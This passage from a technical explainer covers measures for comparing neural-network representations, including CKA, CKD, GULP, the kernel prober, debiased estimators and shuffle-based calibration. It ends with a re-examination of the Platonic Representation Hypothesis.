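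The angle whose cosine is CKA satisfies the triangle inequality. In this example, the angles are 45, 45 and 90 degrees. CKD also satisfies it, with distances of 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41, which places the square exactly halfway between the single neurons. CKD² does not, since 0.5 + 0.5 is less than 2, so one has to take its square root before using it in a method that assumes a distance.

Unlike the angle, CKD is an ordinary straight-line distance, so one can place any number of layers on an exact map. Xiong and colleagues start from a table G of the HSIC between every two layers. If the columns of U are the eigenvectors of G and the diagonal matrix Λ holds its eigenvalues, the rows of UΛ^(1/2) are coordinates for the layers, and the distances between them equal the CKD values. Estimates from samples can produce small negative eigenvalues, which the researchers set to zero.

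For the square and three of its altered versions, two dimensions are enough:

| Layer | Position on the map |
|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 0) |
| Rotated | (0.5, 0) |
| Stretched | (4.5, 0) |
| Swapped | (0, 0.5) |

The stretched layer is at a distance of 4 from the original, and the swapped layer is at 0.71. These are the square roots of the earlier values, 16 and 0.5. With many layers, an exact map usually needs more than two dimensions, so a two-dimensional picture is again an approximation.

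Xiong and colleagues used such a map to compare four image networks with recordings from three visual areas in each of two monkeys. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) had already plotted many recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, in two dimensions. The networks clustered by architecture whether the distances came from CKA or singular vector CCA.

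A map based on CKD is also sensitive to scale. One layer with large activations, like the stretched square, is placed far from everything else and makes the remaining differences look small. Dividing each centered Gram matrix by its own length before computing distances avoids this. The distance between two layers is then √(2 − 2·CKA), which ignores scale, satisfies the triangle inequality and still allows an exact map. On that map, the stretched layer is 0.66 from the original and the swapped one is 1.00, the reverse of their order under CKD. However, because these distances depend on CKA, they lack the unbiased estimates available for CKD².

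## Choosing the kernel by the prediction tasks that matter

The comparisons so far mostly used the linear kernel, and another kernel can give a very different score for the same two layers. The kernel determines which differences between activations affect the score and how far apart two activations can be and still count as similar.

Suppose eight photographs cover every combination of animal (cat or dog), size (large or small) and background (indoors or outdoors). In layer P, the first neuron outputs 5 for cats and −5 for dogs, and the second outputs 1 for large animals and −1 for small ones. Layer Q has the same first neuron, but its second neuron outputs 1 for indoor photographs and −1 for outdoor ones. The median distance between two photographs is 10 in both layers.

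| Kernel | CKA between P and Q |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.998 |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 (the median distance) | 0.998 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 (0.2 times the median) | 0.89 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 (0.1 times the median) | 0.46 |

The linear kernel gives a nearly perfect score because the animal neuron dominates both layers. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, every cat has a similarity of almost 0 to every dog, so the score depends much more on how each layer arranges the four cats among themselves and the four dogs among themselves. Within each species, layer P groups the animals by size and layer Q groups them by background.

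The kernel also determines which changes to a layer the distance cannot detect. The linear and Gaussian kernels both ignore rotations, and preprocessing can make them ignore other changes too. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025), a study of 64 vision models, scales every activation vector to length 1. The linear kernel then becomes the cosine similarity between two activations, which ignores how strongly a layer responds to an input overall.

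### Setting the bandwidth

The usual rule sets σ to the median distance between pairs of activations, or to a fixed multiple of it. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) describes the median as a reasonable middle ground. Nearly every pair has a similarity of 0 if σ is far below most of the distances, or 1 if it is far above them. The rule is the default in a popular software package but has very little theory behind it.

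A very wide Gaussian kernel gives nearly the same CKA as the linear kernel. When σ is much larger than the distance d between two activations, exp(−d²/2σ²) is close to 1 − d²/2σ². Centering removes the constant 1 and turns the matrix of squared distances into −2 times the centered linear Gram matrix, which leaves the centered linear Gram matrix divided by σ². *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and kernel PCA* (2026) reports that the difference between the Gaussian and linear CKA scores shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². It also cites a rule of thumb that the near-linear behaviour begins when σ, in units of the median distance, roughly equals the ratio of the largest distance in the data to the median. In the example this ratio is 1.02, which is consistent with the match between the first two rows of the table. In a layer with a few extreme outliers,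 σ would have to be several times the median.

As the bandwidth σ shrinks, the Gaussian Gram matrix approaches the identity matrix, provided no two activations coincide. The CKA between any two layers then approaches 1, whatever they represent. A narrow bandwidth is therefore useful only if it still leaves each input with some neighbours.

In the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, a narrow bandwidth (σ equal to 0.2 times the median) lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 80.6%. This may be because networks trained from different starting weights agree less on fine distinctions than on large ones. If so, the narrow kernel was measuring real differences between the networks, and those differences lowered its score.

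A narrow Gaussian kernel also needs more data than a linear one. Ciernik and colleagues computed CKA on growing subsets of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, until the scores stopped changing. Linear CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images, while Gaussian CKA with σ at 0.2 times the median needed 30,000. Even with 30,000 images, the Gaussian scores varied slightly more across 500 random subsets than the linear scores did with 10,000. The two kernels still gave highly correlated scores across pairs of models. Linear CKA therefore seems a sensible default for broad comparisons of many models, with a narrow Gaussian kernel reserved for questions about fine distinctions.

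Some researchers tune the bandwidth multiple instead of fixing it. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) chooses one for each model, based on how well and how stably a few factors reproduce the model's similarity matrix. That suits a study of each model's own structure, but when comparing two layers, tuning each separately could make a difference in bandwidth look like a difference in representation.

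When labels are available, the bandwidth σ can be chosen to maximize the CKA between the layer's Gram matrix and an "ideal" one, in which two inputs are similar exactly when they belong to the same class, but this can give much lower classification accuracy than the best bandwidth. Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt (2026), in *The Confidence Score*, tested the method on eight small datasets, using the data themselves instead of network activations. On a dataset of wines, the chosen bandwidth gave an accuracy of 97.8%, close to the best bandwidth's 98.9%. The gap was larger on a glass dataset (77.1% compared with 89.9%) and on sonar signals (70.7% compared with 87.0%).

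The rule fails because it favors kernels that make all members of a class alike, which a classifier doesn't need. Suppose two classes are the same size, and each input has a similarity of 1 to one partner from its own class and 0 to all other inputs. A classifier can label every input correctly from its partner, but the CKA with the ideal matrix is only 0.58 for eight inputs and 0.04 for 1,000. To find a kernel that suits certain predictions, it is better to compare the predictions themselves.

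### Defining distance by predictions

*GULP* ("GULP is Uniform Linear Probing"; Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) proposed a distance between representations based on how much the predictions made from them differ. *Uniform Kernel Prober* (Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur, 2025) extended it from the linear kernel to any bounded, continuous kernel. Both methods train a predictor on each layer's activations for the same target, and measure how far apart the two sets of predictions are for the target that makes this difference largest.

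A target here is any list z of n numbers, one for each input. Kernel ridge regression predicts it with a function f from the kernel's RKHS, chosen to minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ||f||²,

where xᵢ is the layer's activation for input i. The first term measures the errors, and the second penalizes complicated functions, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. With the linear kernel, f(x) = w·x and ||f|| = ||w||, so the predictor is a linear probe for a numerical target with a penalty on large weights.

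The predictions depend only on the Gram matrix K:

1. The best f is a weighted sum of the kernel functions at the inputs, f = Σⱼ αⱼk(xⱼ, ·). Any component of f at right angles to all of these would add to the penalty without changing a prediction.
2. The predictions for the n inputs are then Kα, and ||f||² = αᵀKα.
3. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives (K + nλI)α = z.
4. The predictions are therefore Kα = K(K + nλI)⁻¹z.

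Write S_K for the matrix K(K + nλI)⁻¹ and S_L for the corresponding matrix of the second layer. The two sets of predictions differ by (S_K − S_L)z. Both papers define the distance as the largest root-mean-square difference over all targets of norm at most 1, which for a sample means that the mean of the zᵢ² is at most 1. They compute it with the formula

d² = tr(S_K²) + tr(S_L²) − 2tr(S_K S_L),

which is the sum of the squared entries of S_K − S_L.

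The definition uses the largest gap, but the formula gives an upper bound on it, because both proofs move the search for the worst target inside the average over inputs, which in effect allows each input its own worst target. The largest gap is the largest eigenvalue of S_K − S_L in absolute value, while the formula combines all the eigenvalues by summing their squares.

If two 64-neuron layers have no response patterns in common and λ is close to 0, one layer can predict a target almost perfectly while the other predicts zero everywhere. The largest possible gap is therefore 1, but the formula gives √128, or about 11.3. The formula still defines a valid distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, but it is better understood as an average over targets, as explained below.

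### What the penalty controls

The square from the previous section and its stretched version, with the second neuron's activations tripled, show what λ does. GULP first centers the activations and scales them by a constant to give a mean squared length of 1. The two layers then have the same two response patterns, but the corresponding eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are both 2 for the square and 0.4 and 3.6 for the stretched layer.

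S_K has the same patterns as K but replaces each eigenvalue μ with μ/(μ + nλ), the share of that pattern that the predictions retain. With λ = 0.1 and four inputs, nλ = 0.4. If the target is the first neuron's pattern, (1, 1, −1, −1), predictions from the square retain 2/2.4 = 83% of it and those from the stretched layer retain 0.4/0.8 = 50%, so the predictions differ by 0.33 at every input. If the target is the second neuron's pattern, the shares are 83% and 90%, a difference of 0.07.

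The last column of the table divides tr(S_K S_L) by √(tr(S_K²)·tr(S_L²)), which turns the comparison into a cosine like CKA.

| λ | Largest gap | Formula, d | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.340 | 0.962 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.280 | 0.828 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.781 |

As λ approaches 0, predictors trained on either layer fit any weighted sum of that layer's neurons almost perfectly, even if the neurons respond weakly. The distance then depends only on which weighted sums each layer can form, as in CCA. For two layers of k neurons each, d² at λ = 0 is 2k(1 − ρ), where ρ is the mean squared CCA correlation. When λ is very large, S_K is almost proportional to K, so the cosine approaches linear CKA, which is 0.78 for these two layers. The distances shrink towards 0 because strongly penalized predictors give predictions close to 0, so d values for different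 λ are not comparable.

The same limits hold for other kernels, with the kernel versions of CCA and CKA. But the limit is exactly CKA only if the Gram matrices are centered first, a step that Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur's formula omits.

Kornblith and colleagues rejected this weighting for its arbitrary constant c, which here equals nλ. Boix-Adserà and colleagues reply that prediction gives the penalty a clear meaning, and that varying the penalty is useful because it shows differences between networks at finer or coarser resolution. This is a good answer when the researcher knows how strongly later predictors will be regularized. Otherwise, the choice of λ remains open, and it seems best to report results for several values.

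Very small values of the penalty λ bring back CCA's problem with wide layers. If K is invertible, S_K approaches the identity matrix as λ goes to 0, so the distance between any two layers with invertible K approaches 0. With a Gaussian kernel, this happens at any width if the activations are distinct.

For any fixed λ above 0, though, the distance is zero only when the two kernels agree on every pair of inputs. S_K can be written as I − nλ(K + nλI)⁻¹, so S_K and S_L are equal only if K and L are equal. For GULP, a distance of zero means that the centered and scaled layers differ only by a rotation. The prober likewise has the invariances of its kernel.

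Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur suggest a Gaussian kernel for image tasks in which rotating the picture shouldn't affect the answer. But the kernel is invariant to rotations of the activation vectors, and turning a photograph upside down can change a layer's activations in ways other than rotating them. To test for invariance to image rotation, a researcher would have to include rotated photographs among the inputs.

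### Computing the distance

Computing S_K for n inputs requires inverting an n × n matrix, which takes on the order of n³ operations. Doubling the number of inputs therefore takes about eight times as much computation, compared with four times for CKA once the Gram matrices are available. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur point to two standard approximations. The Nyström method represents the kernel through D of the n inputs, and random Fourier features replace it with D random wave-shaped functions. Either reduces the computation to the order of nD² + D³ operations, which is about 90 times fewer for 5,000 inputs and D = 500. They leave open how much accuracy is lost. GULP can also be computed exactly from covariance matrices between neurons instead of Gram matrices between inputs, which is faster when the layers have fewer neurons than there are inputs.

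Small penalties also require more data. Both papers prove a bound on the error in d² that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but contains a factor of 1/λ³. Halving λ makes the bound about eight times larger, and offsetting that would take 64 times as many inputs. Such bounds are often pessimistic, so far fewer inputs may be enough in practice.

### What CKA implies about decodable information

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that several older measures also compare predictions. They call a linear predictor a decoder and choose its weights w to maximize

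(1/n)zᵀXw − ½wᵀGw,

where X is the centered activation matrix. The first term rewards an output that varies with the target, and the matrix G determines what the decoder pays for. With C for the covariance matrix of the neurons and b for any positive number, the choices are:

| Measure | G | What the penalty discourages |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | C | Large outputs |
| GULP | C + λI | Large outputs and large weights |
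| Linear CKA | bI | Large weights |

For linear CKA, the best weights are Xᵀz/(nb), so each neuron's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target. The signal decoded from the first layer is then Kz/(nb), where K = XXᵀ, and the signal from the second layer is Lz/(nb). Their inner product is proportional to zᵀKLz. If the target's values are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the average of zᵀKLz over random targets is tr(KL). Dividing this by the geometric mean of the corresponding averages for each layer with itself, tr(K²) and tr(L²), gives CKA.

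CKA is therefore the average agreement between two decoders over random targets, scaled so that identical layers score 1. For instance, the square and its swapped version have a CKA of 0.5, which means that the signals decoded from the two layers overlap, on average, half as much as those decoded from the same layer.

However, these decoders multiply each of the target's components by the corresponding eigenvalue and aren't optimized to reproduce the target accurately. In the stretched layer, the second neuron's pattern therefore comes out nine times as strong as the first's. This is another way to see why large components dominate CKA. A high score means that decoders that give large components more weight produce similar outputs, but the best possible predictors may still differ.

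The same argument applies to distances. Xiong and colleagues note that CKD is the average distance between decoded signals over random tasks. Harvey and colleagues show that, for GULP, d² is the expected squared gap between the two predictions, summed over the inputs. The formula that Boix-Adserà and colleagues derived as a maximum is therefore an average, up to the factor n. In the example with λ = 0.1, d² is 0.116, so the root-mean-square gap per input is √(0.116/4) = 0.17 for a random target, compared with 0.33 for the worst target.

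Harvey and colleagues also relate decoding to the Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer's activations to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. If this distance is small after suitable scaling, the average gap between decoders must be small too. The reverse holds only when the two kernel matrices differ in few dimensions. With both matrices scaled to a trace of 1, the average gap is at most 2/√R, where R is the effective number of dimensions in which they differ. For R = 100, the average gap is at most 0.2, although the Procrustes distance can be much larger. Many small differences in shape can therefore have little effect on a typical prediction.

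### Tests on trained networks

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 pretrained image classifiers, using 10,000 ImageNet images to estimate the distance between each of the 666 pairs of networks. They then gave 5,000 images random Gaussian labels, fitted a ridge regression to these labels on each network's representations, and measured how much each pair's predictions differed on 3,000 other images. For every ridge penalty they tried, GULP with the same penalty ranked the pairs by this difference more accurately than CKA, CCA or projection-weighted CCA.

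This test is less demanding than it sounds because random labels contain nothing to learn, so it only measures whether two predictors respond alike to noise. It also uses the same kind of target that the distance averages over. The result confirms that the distance carries over to new images, but it doesn't show that the distance predicts differences on realistic tasks. In preliminary experiments with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting categories, GULP no longer predicted the differences.

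Varying the penalty λ revealed different aspects of the networks. Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared fully connected networks of 1 to 10 layers trained on the MNIST digits. With λ = 10⁻⁶, GULP arranged the networks largely by how many independent patterns their last hidden layer contained. With λ = 0.01, it grouped them by depth, and with λ = 1, the result resembled that of CKA.

Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur ran a similar test of the prober on 50 fully connected MNIST networks, 200 to 900 neurons wide and 1 to 10 layers deep. They computed distances between the last hidden layers on 5,000 test images. For the prediction tasks, they again assigned random Gaussian labels to 5,000 images, but fitted kernel ridge regressions with a Gaussian kernel and averaged the results over ten such tasks. They present the rank correlations as charts, without exact values.

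With a task bandwidth of 0.1 and a task penalty of 0.01, the prober's distances correlated strongly with the differences in predictions, most strongly when its own penalty was also 0.01. CCA and linear CKA did much worse, and GULP's results depended heavily on its penalty. With a task penalty of 1, the prober's correlation was moderate and CCA's was negative. When the task bandwidth was 1, no measure showed a consistent pattern at either task penalty. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur suggest that more samples might help.

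Gaussian CKA did about as well as the prober throughout, and the two measures were almost linearly related. Their advantage over linear CKA seems to come mainly from matching the kernel to the task. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur accept that either measure would work in practice but prefer the prober because it satisfies the triangle inequality. With that property, a researcher who knows two networks' distances to a common baseline can put an upper limit on the distance between the two networks.

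Their other experiment compared 35 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, whose representations had between 400 and 4,096 dimensions, on 3,000 validation images with σ = 10 and λ = 1. The prober's distances put the 17 ResNets and RegNets in one cluster, well apart from the MobileNets and ConvNeXts. This separation held across a range of bandwidths and penalties, and the clusters were clearer than with CKA. But 14 of the 17 networks were RegNets, so the largest cluster consists mainly of closely related architectures. The experiment shows that the distance responds to architecture. Because it included no prediction task, it leaves open whether those differences matter for predictions.

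### One task or many

Like linear probing, this family of measures relies on simple predictors trained on frozen activations. But a linear probe compares its predictions with the correct labels for one chosen task, while GULP and the prober compare two layers' predictions with each other over a whole range of targets. They need no labels, and they can reveal differences that a researcher wouldn't have thought to test. They can't show whether either layer's predictions are accurate, because if both layers fail to represent snow, their predictions about it will still match.

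Averaging over tasks can also hide the one that matters. Suppose a layer has 64 independent response patterns, one of which shows whether a photograph contains snow. A second layer is identical except that it lacks this pattern. With 1,000 photographs and a penalty close to 0, the root-mean-square gap between the two layers' predictions for a random target is only about 0.03. If the target is instead 1 for photographs with snow and −1 for those without, with equal numbers of each, the gap is 1. Taking the true maximum over targets would reveal this difference, but the maximum can just as easily come from a pattern that no one would want to predict.

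Harvey and colleagues' result also lets a researcher average agreement over a chosen set of tasks, instead of using one task or all possible tasks. Their general formula for the average agreement contains a matrix K_z, whose entries are the averages of zᵢzⱼ over the targets. Random targets make K_z the identity matrix. A researcher who can list the relevant tasks, for example twenty properties of a photograph, can instead compute K_z from their labels. Harvey and colleagues also suggest reporting the best and worst agreement over all targets, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(S_K S_L + S_L S_K) when the decoders are ridge regressions.

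## Sampling enough inputs and setting a baseline for chance

Researchers compute CKA on a sample of inputs, often about a thousand images. If the layers are wide, the score from a sample of that size can be high even when the two layers are unrelated.

### Why unrelated layers can score 0.8

Suppose that two layers have d neurons each, and that all their activations are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited inputs, their linear CKA would be 0. With n inputs, we can estimate it from the Gram matrices K and L:

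1. A diagonal entry is the inner product of an activation vector with itself. It adds up d squares that average 1, so it is about d in both layers.
2. An off-diagonal entry adds up d products of unrelated numbers. It averages 0, and its square averages d.
3. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ. The n diagonal entries contribute about d² each and the off-diagonal products average 0, so the sum is about nd².
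4. The denominator is √(ΣKᵢⱼ²·ΣLᵢⱼ²). In each sum, the n diagonal entries contribute about d² each and the roughly n² off-diagonal entries about d each, which makes nd² + n²d.
5. CKA is therefore about nd²/(nd² + n²d) = d/(d + n), or (d/n)/(1 + d/n).

The score is high because every input is similar to itself in any layer, and these self-similarities dominate the Gram matrix when there are more neurons than inputs. Centering hardly changes the score when n is large.

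| Neurons per layer | 1,024 inputs | 10,240 inputs | 102,400 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Reducing the chance score to 0.05 requires 19 times as many inputs as neurons, or about 78,000 inputs for a layer of 4,096 neurons. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation for layers of different widths, equivalent to the geometric mean of the two equal-width scores. With 1,024 inputs, the equal-width scores are 0.50 for 1,024 neurons and 0.80 for 4,096, so a layer of 1,024 compared with a layer of 4,096 would score about √(0.50·0.80) = 0.63 by chance.

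Neurons in a trained network are correlated, which lowers the chance score. For correlated neurons, the same derivation gives a formula with d replaced by the effective dimension γ = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the layer's principal components. γ equals d when all directions vary equally and is smaller when a few dominate. The earlier layer with one eigenvalue of 10 and twenty of 1 has 21 neurons but an effective dimension of 7.5. A layer of 4,096 neurons with γ = 50 would have a chance score of about 0.05 on 1,024 inputs, compared with the 0.8 calculated using d.

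In practice, wider layers still need a higher score to beat chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared pretrained image networks from two families, using the same 1,024 images throughout. Within each family, the networks differed only in width. The score needed to beat chance correlated at 0.88 with the combined width of the two layers being compared.

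Small samples also inflate the scores of related layers. If each neuron in one Gaussian layer has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in the other and none with the rest, the true CKA is 0.25. With n inputs, however, the score is about (d + 0.25n)/(d + n). At d = 4,096 and n = 1,024, that is 0.85, barely above the 0.80 for unrelated layers. Gröger and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true similarity.

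### Leaving out each input's similarity to itself

The obvious remedy is to leave out the diagonal. Song, Smola and colleagues (2012) derived an estimator of HSIC that does this and also centers the matrices without using the same input twice in any term. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentered Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and write sum(A) for the sum of all the entries of a matrix A. Then

HSIC_u = [tr(K̃L̃) + sum(K̃)·sum(L̃)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·sum(K̃L̃)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

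The unbiased estimator of HSIC has an average equal to the true HSIC over repeated samples of inputs. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in both the numerator and the denominator. Murphy and colleagues note that debiased CKA can range from −1 to 1, while ordinary CKA can't be negative.

We can assign the four corners of the square from the earlier sections to the inputs A, B, C and D in 24 ways. Eight of these assignments only rotate or reflect the original square, so they have a CKA of 1 with it. The other 16, including the swap of A and B, have a CKA of 0.5. A random assignment therefore has a CKA of 0.67 on average, so the swapped square's 0.5 is below chance.

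For the original square with itself, tr(K̃K̃) = 16, sum(K̃) = −8 and sum(K̃K̃) = 16, so HSIC_u = (16 + 64/6 − 16)/4 = 2.67. For the swapped version, the first term is 0, so HSIC_u = (0 + 64/6 − 16)/4 = −1.33 and debiased CKA is −0.5. The average debiased CKA over all 24 assignments is (8·1 − 16·0.5)/24 = 0, the expected value for chance.

Murphy and colleagues used ordinary and debiased CKA to compare two image networks with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images. As controls, they shuffled the images in the brain data or replaced the data with random numbers. Ordinary CKA gave high scores to the random numbers and scored the shuffled scans only slightly below the real ones. Debiased CKA was about zero for both controls and small but positive for some of the real scans. It also reproduced a known pattern, in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble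 later layers. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, debiased CKA showed no alignment, although ordinary CKA was well above zero.

Ordinary CKA gives shuffled brain scans and random numbers different scores, and Murphy and colleagues suggest this is because it responds partly to the general structure of brain data. Effective dimension may be a simpler explanation. Neighbouring points in a scan are correlated, which lowers both the effective dimension and the chance score, and shuffling the images leaves those correlations intact. The random numbers had no such correlations, even when the researchers matched the mean and spread of each point in the scan.

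Debiased CKA still has a small bias because it is a ratio, and the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally not unbiased. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists.

### When the neurons are a sample too

The correction for inputs assumes that the researcher has recorded every neuron of interest. This is usually true for an artificial network but not for a brain, where electrodes pick up a tiny fraction of the cells. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that debiased CKA is too low when only some of the neurons are recorded.

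Linear HSIC sums the squared covariances between pairs of neurons. Between two networks, every pair contains two different neurons. In the denominator, each layer is compared with itself, so some pairs contain the same neuron twice, and a neuron's covariance with itself is its full variance. These pairs inflate the denominator and lower the score. With N recorded neurons, they make up 1/N of all pairs, so they matter most when few neurons are recorded.

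If the neurons have equal variance, debiased CKA is on average about

CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/N₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/N₂)),

where CKA is the true value, γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective dimensions of the full populations, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons. Take two perfectly aligned populations with an effective dimension of 300 and record 200 neurons from each. The expected score is 1/(1 + 299/200) = 0.40, however many inputs one uses.

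Chun and colleagues correct this by also leaving out pairs that contain the same neuron twice. In simulations, their estimator recovered the true CKA even from small samples of neurons. A slight bias remains because the result is still a ratio. You can reduce this bias by averaging the HSIC estimates from several independent trials before dividing.

This correction can give the wrong answer to a question about the recorded neurons themselves. Gröger and colleagues applied it to simulated layers with a shared signal and independent noise in each neuron. The corrected score stayed near its maximum, far above debiased CKA, probably because the correction estimates how similar two unlimited populations of neurons would be, and the independent noise averages out in an unlimited population. For two artificial networks with every neuron recorded, correcting only for the inputs seems better.

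### How precisely CKD can be estimated

CKD² is a sum of HSIC terms without a ratio, so correcting each term makes the whole estimate unbiased. Xiong and colleagues use the correction for inputs and neurons in the two terms that compare a layer with itself, and the correction for inputs alone in the term between the layers. For M inputs and samples of N_X and N_Y neurons, they prove that the variance of the estimate satisfies

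Var ≤ C(CKD²·ε + ε²), where ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y.

The constant C depends on how extreme the activations can be. When the two layers clearly differ, the first term dominates, and halving the typical error takes about four times as many inputs and neurons. It takes only twice as many when the layers are nearly identical, because the second term then dominates.

The dimension of the input space, which is very large for photographs, doesn't appear in ε. In the proof for HSIC, which the researchers extend to CKD, the estimate is an average over many small groups, each with four inputs and one neuron from each network. Pairs of groups with no member in common contribute nothing to the variance. Two random groups share an input with probability about 16/M and share a given network's neuron with probability 1/N. These probabilities depend only on the sample sizes.

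Estimating CKD requires only averages over inputs, not knowledge of how each neuron responds to every possible input, which would be much harder to learn. Under a standard smoothness assumption, the error in estimating a neuron's full response from M inputs with D dimensions shrinks as M^(−2/(2 + D)). Halving that error takes 64 times as many inputs when D = 10 and 2⁵¹ times as many when D = 100.

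Xiong and colleagues show that dimension doesn't affect C if the activations are bounded, and they give weaker conditions for unbounded ones. They did not try to make C tight, so the bound shows how fast the error shrinks but doesn't give usable error bars.

Their main practical advice, which follows from the form of ε, is to keep the numbers of inputs and neurons about equal. Suppose a laboratory can record a million activation values from each of two brains. With 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each brain, ε = 0.0001 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0201. With 1,000 of each, ε = 0.003, nearly seven times smaller. The variance followed this pattern in trained image networks and in recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. If a researcher has every neuron of two artificial networks and asks only about those networks, there is no neuron sampling error, and more inputs always help.

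Xiong and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for error bars. It draws new samples from the observed inputs and neurons, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the estimate varies. It becomes unreliable when the true distance is zero or close to it, as a simpler case shows. Suppose we estimate the square of an average whose true value is 0, using n measurements with variance 1. The square of the sample average x̄ has a variance of about 2/n². A bootstrap sample has the average x̄ + e, where e is a new error, so its square differs from x̄² by 2x̄e + e². The term 2x̄e is absent from the original problem because the true average is 0, and it makes the bootstrap variance three times too large on average. CKD² is also a squared quantity, so it has the same problem at zero distance. For that case, they recommend a permutation test or a modified bootstrap.

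### Calibrating a score by shuffling the inputs

Debiasing requires a separate derivation for each measure. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the chance level by shuffling, which works for any similarity score. The MMD test described earlier shuffles which set each activation belongs to. This test keeps the two layers separate and shuffles which activations form a pair:

1. Compute the score s with the inputs correctly paired.
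2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, so that a photograph's activation in one network is paired with a random photograph's activation in the other, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat this many times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles.
4. Sort all the scores, including s, and take the one 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, that is the 191st of 201.
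5. Compute the p-value as in the MMD test, from the number of shuffled scores at least as large as s.
6. Compute the calibrated score as (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

The last step keeps a perfect score at 1 and sets zero near the top of the range of scores that chance produces. In the Gaussian example with 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs, τ is close to 0.80, so the raw score of 0.85 becomes about 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which is the true CKA. Calibration can also reverse a ranking. Two Gaussian layers of 1,024 neurons with a raw score of 0.70 look less similar than the first pair, but their threshold is about 0.50, so their calibrated score is 0.40, higher than the first pair's 0.25.

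In simulations, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, so debiased CKA is enough if one needs only a score for a single pair of layers. The shuffles add a p-value. They are fast because, as in the MMD test, they reuse the same kernel values. On a 2017 graphics card, 200 shuffles of linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the sample contains ten frames from each of a hundred videos, shuffling individual frames breaks up groups of similar frames, which makes the p-value invalid. Gröger and colleagues suggest shuffling within groups or moving whole groups together.

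### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. For networks of 24 and 32 layers, this is the highest of 768 scores. Even if the networks are unrelated, some scores will be above average by chance, and the highest tends to be higher when there are more layers to compare. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for unrelated networks, the expected gap between the highest score and the average is at most proportional to σ√(log m) for m pairs, where σ measures how much a chance score varies. For the same σ, this bound is about 2.6 times higher for two networks of 128 layers than for two networks of 2 layers.

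Simulations confirmed that calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't solve the problem. The shuffled scores have to go through the same selection as the real score. In each round, one applies a single shuffle to all the layers of the second network, recomputes the whole table of scores and records its maximum. The threshold and p-value then come from these maxima. Using one shuffle for all layers matters because neighbouring layers are similar, and separate shuffles would treat them as independent.

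Calibrating the maximum score over all pairs of layers gives a valid test of whether any pair is related, but the size of the calibrated score can be misleading when layers have different chance levels. Suppose one pair scores 0.60 and would score 0.10 by chance, while another scores 0.55 and would score 0.50 by chance. The best real score is 0.60, from the first pair, but the best shuffled score is about 0.50, from the second. The calibrated maximum is therefore (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20, whereas the first pair calibrated alone would get (0.60 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.56. A single layer with a high effective dimension, and so a high chance level, can lower the score of the whole network.

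### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections have changed the debate about an influential claim. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks process images and others process text. To test this, they ran images through vision models and the matching captions through language models. Better language models had higher similarity scores with the vision models.

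Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. They used three families of language models and five of vision models, giving 204 model pairs. The ratio of neurons to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the chance scores could differ greatly. For each pair, they took the best score over all layers, as in the original study, and calibrated it.

They also measured neighbourhood overlap. For each input, they found the ten most similar inputs in each network and computed the share that appeared in both lists. By chance, each of the ten would be in the other list with probability 10/1,023, so the chance score is about 0.01 regardless of layer width.

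The table gives the correlation between the similarity scores and the capability of the language model.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
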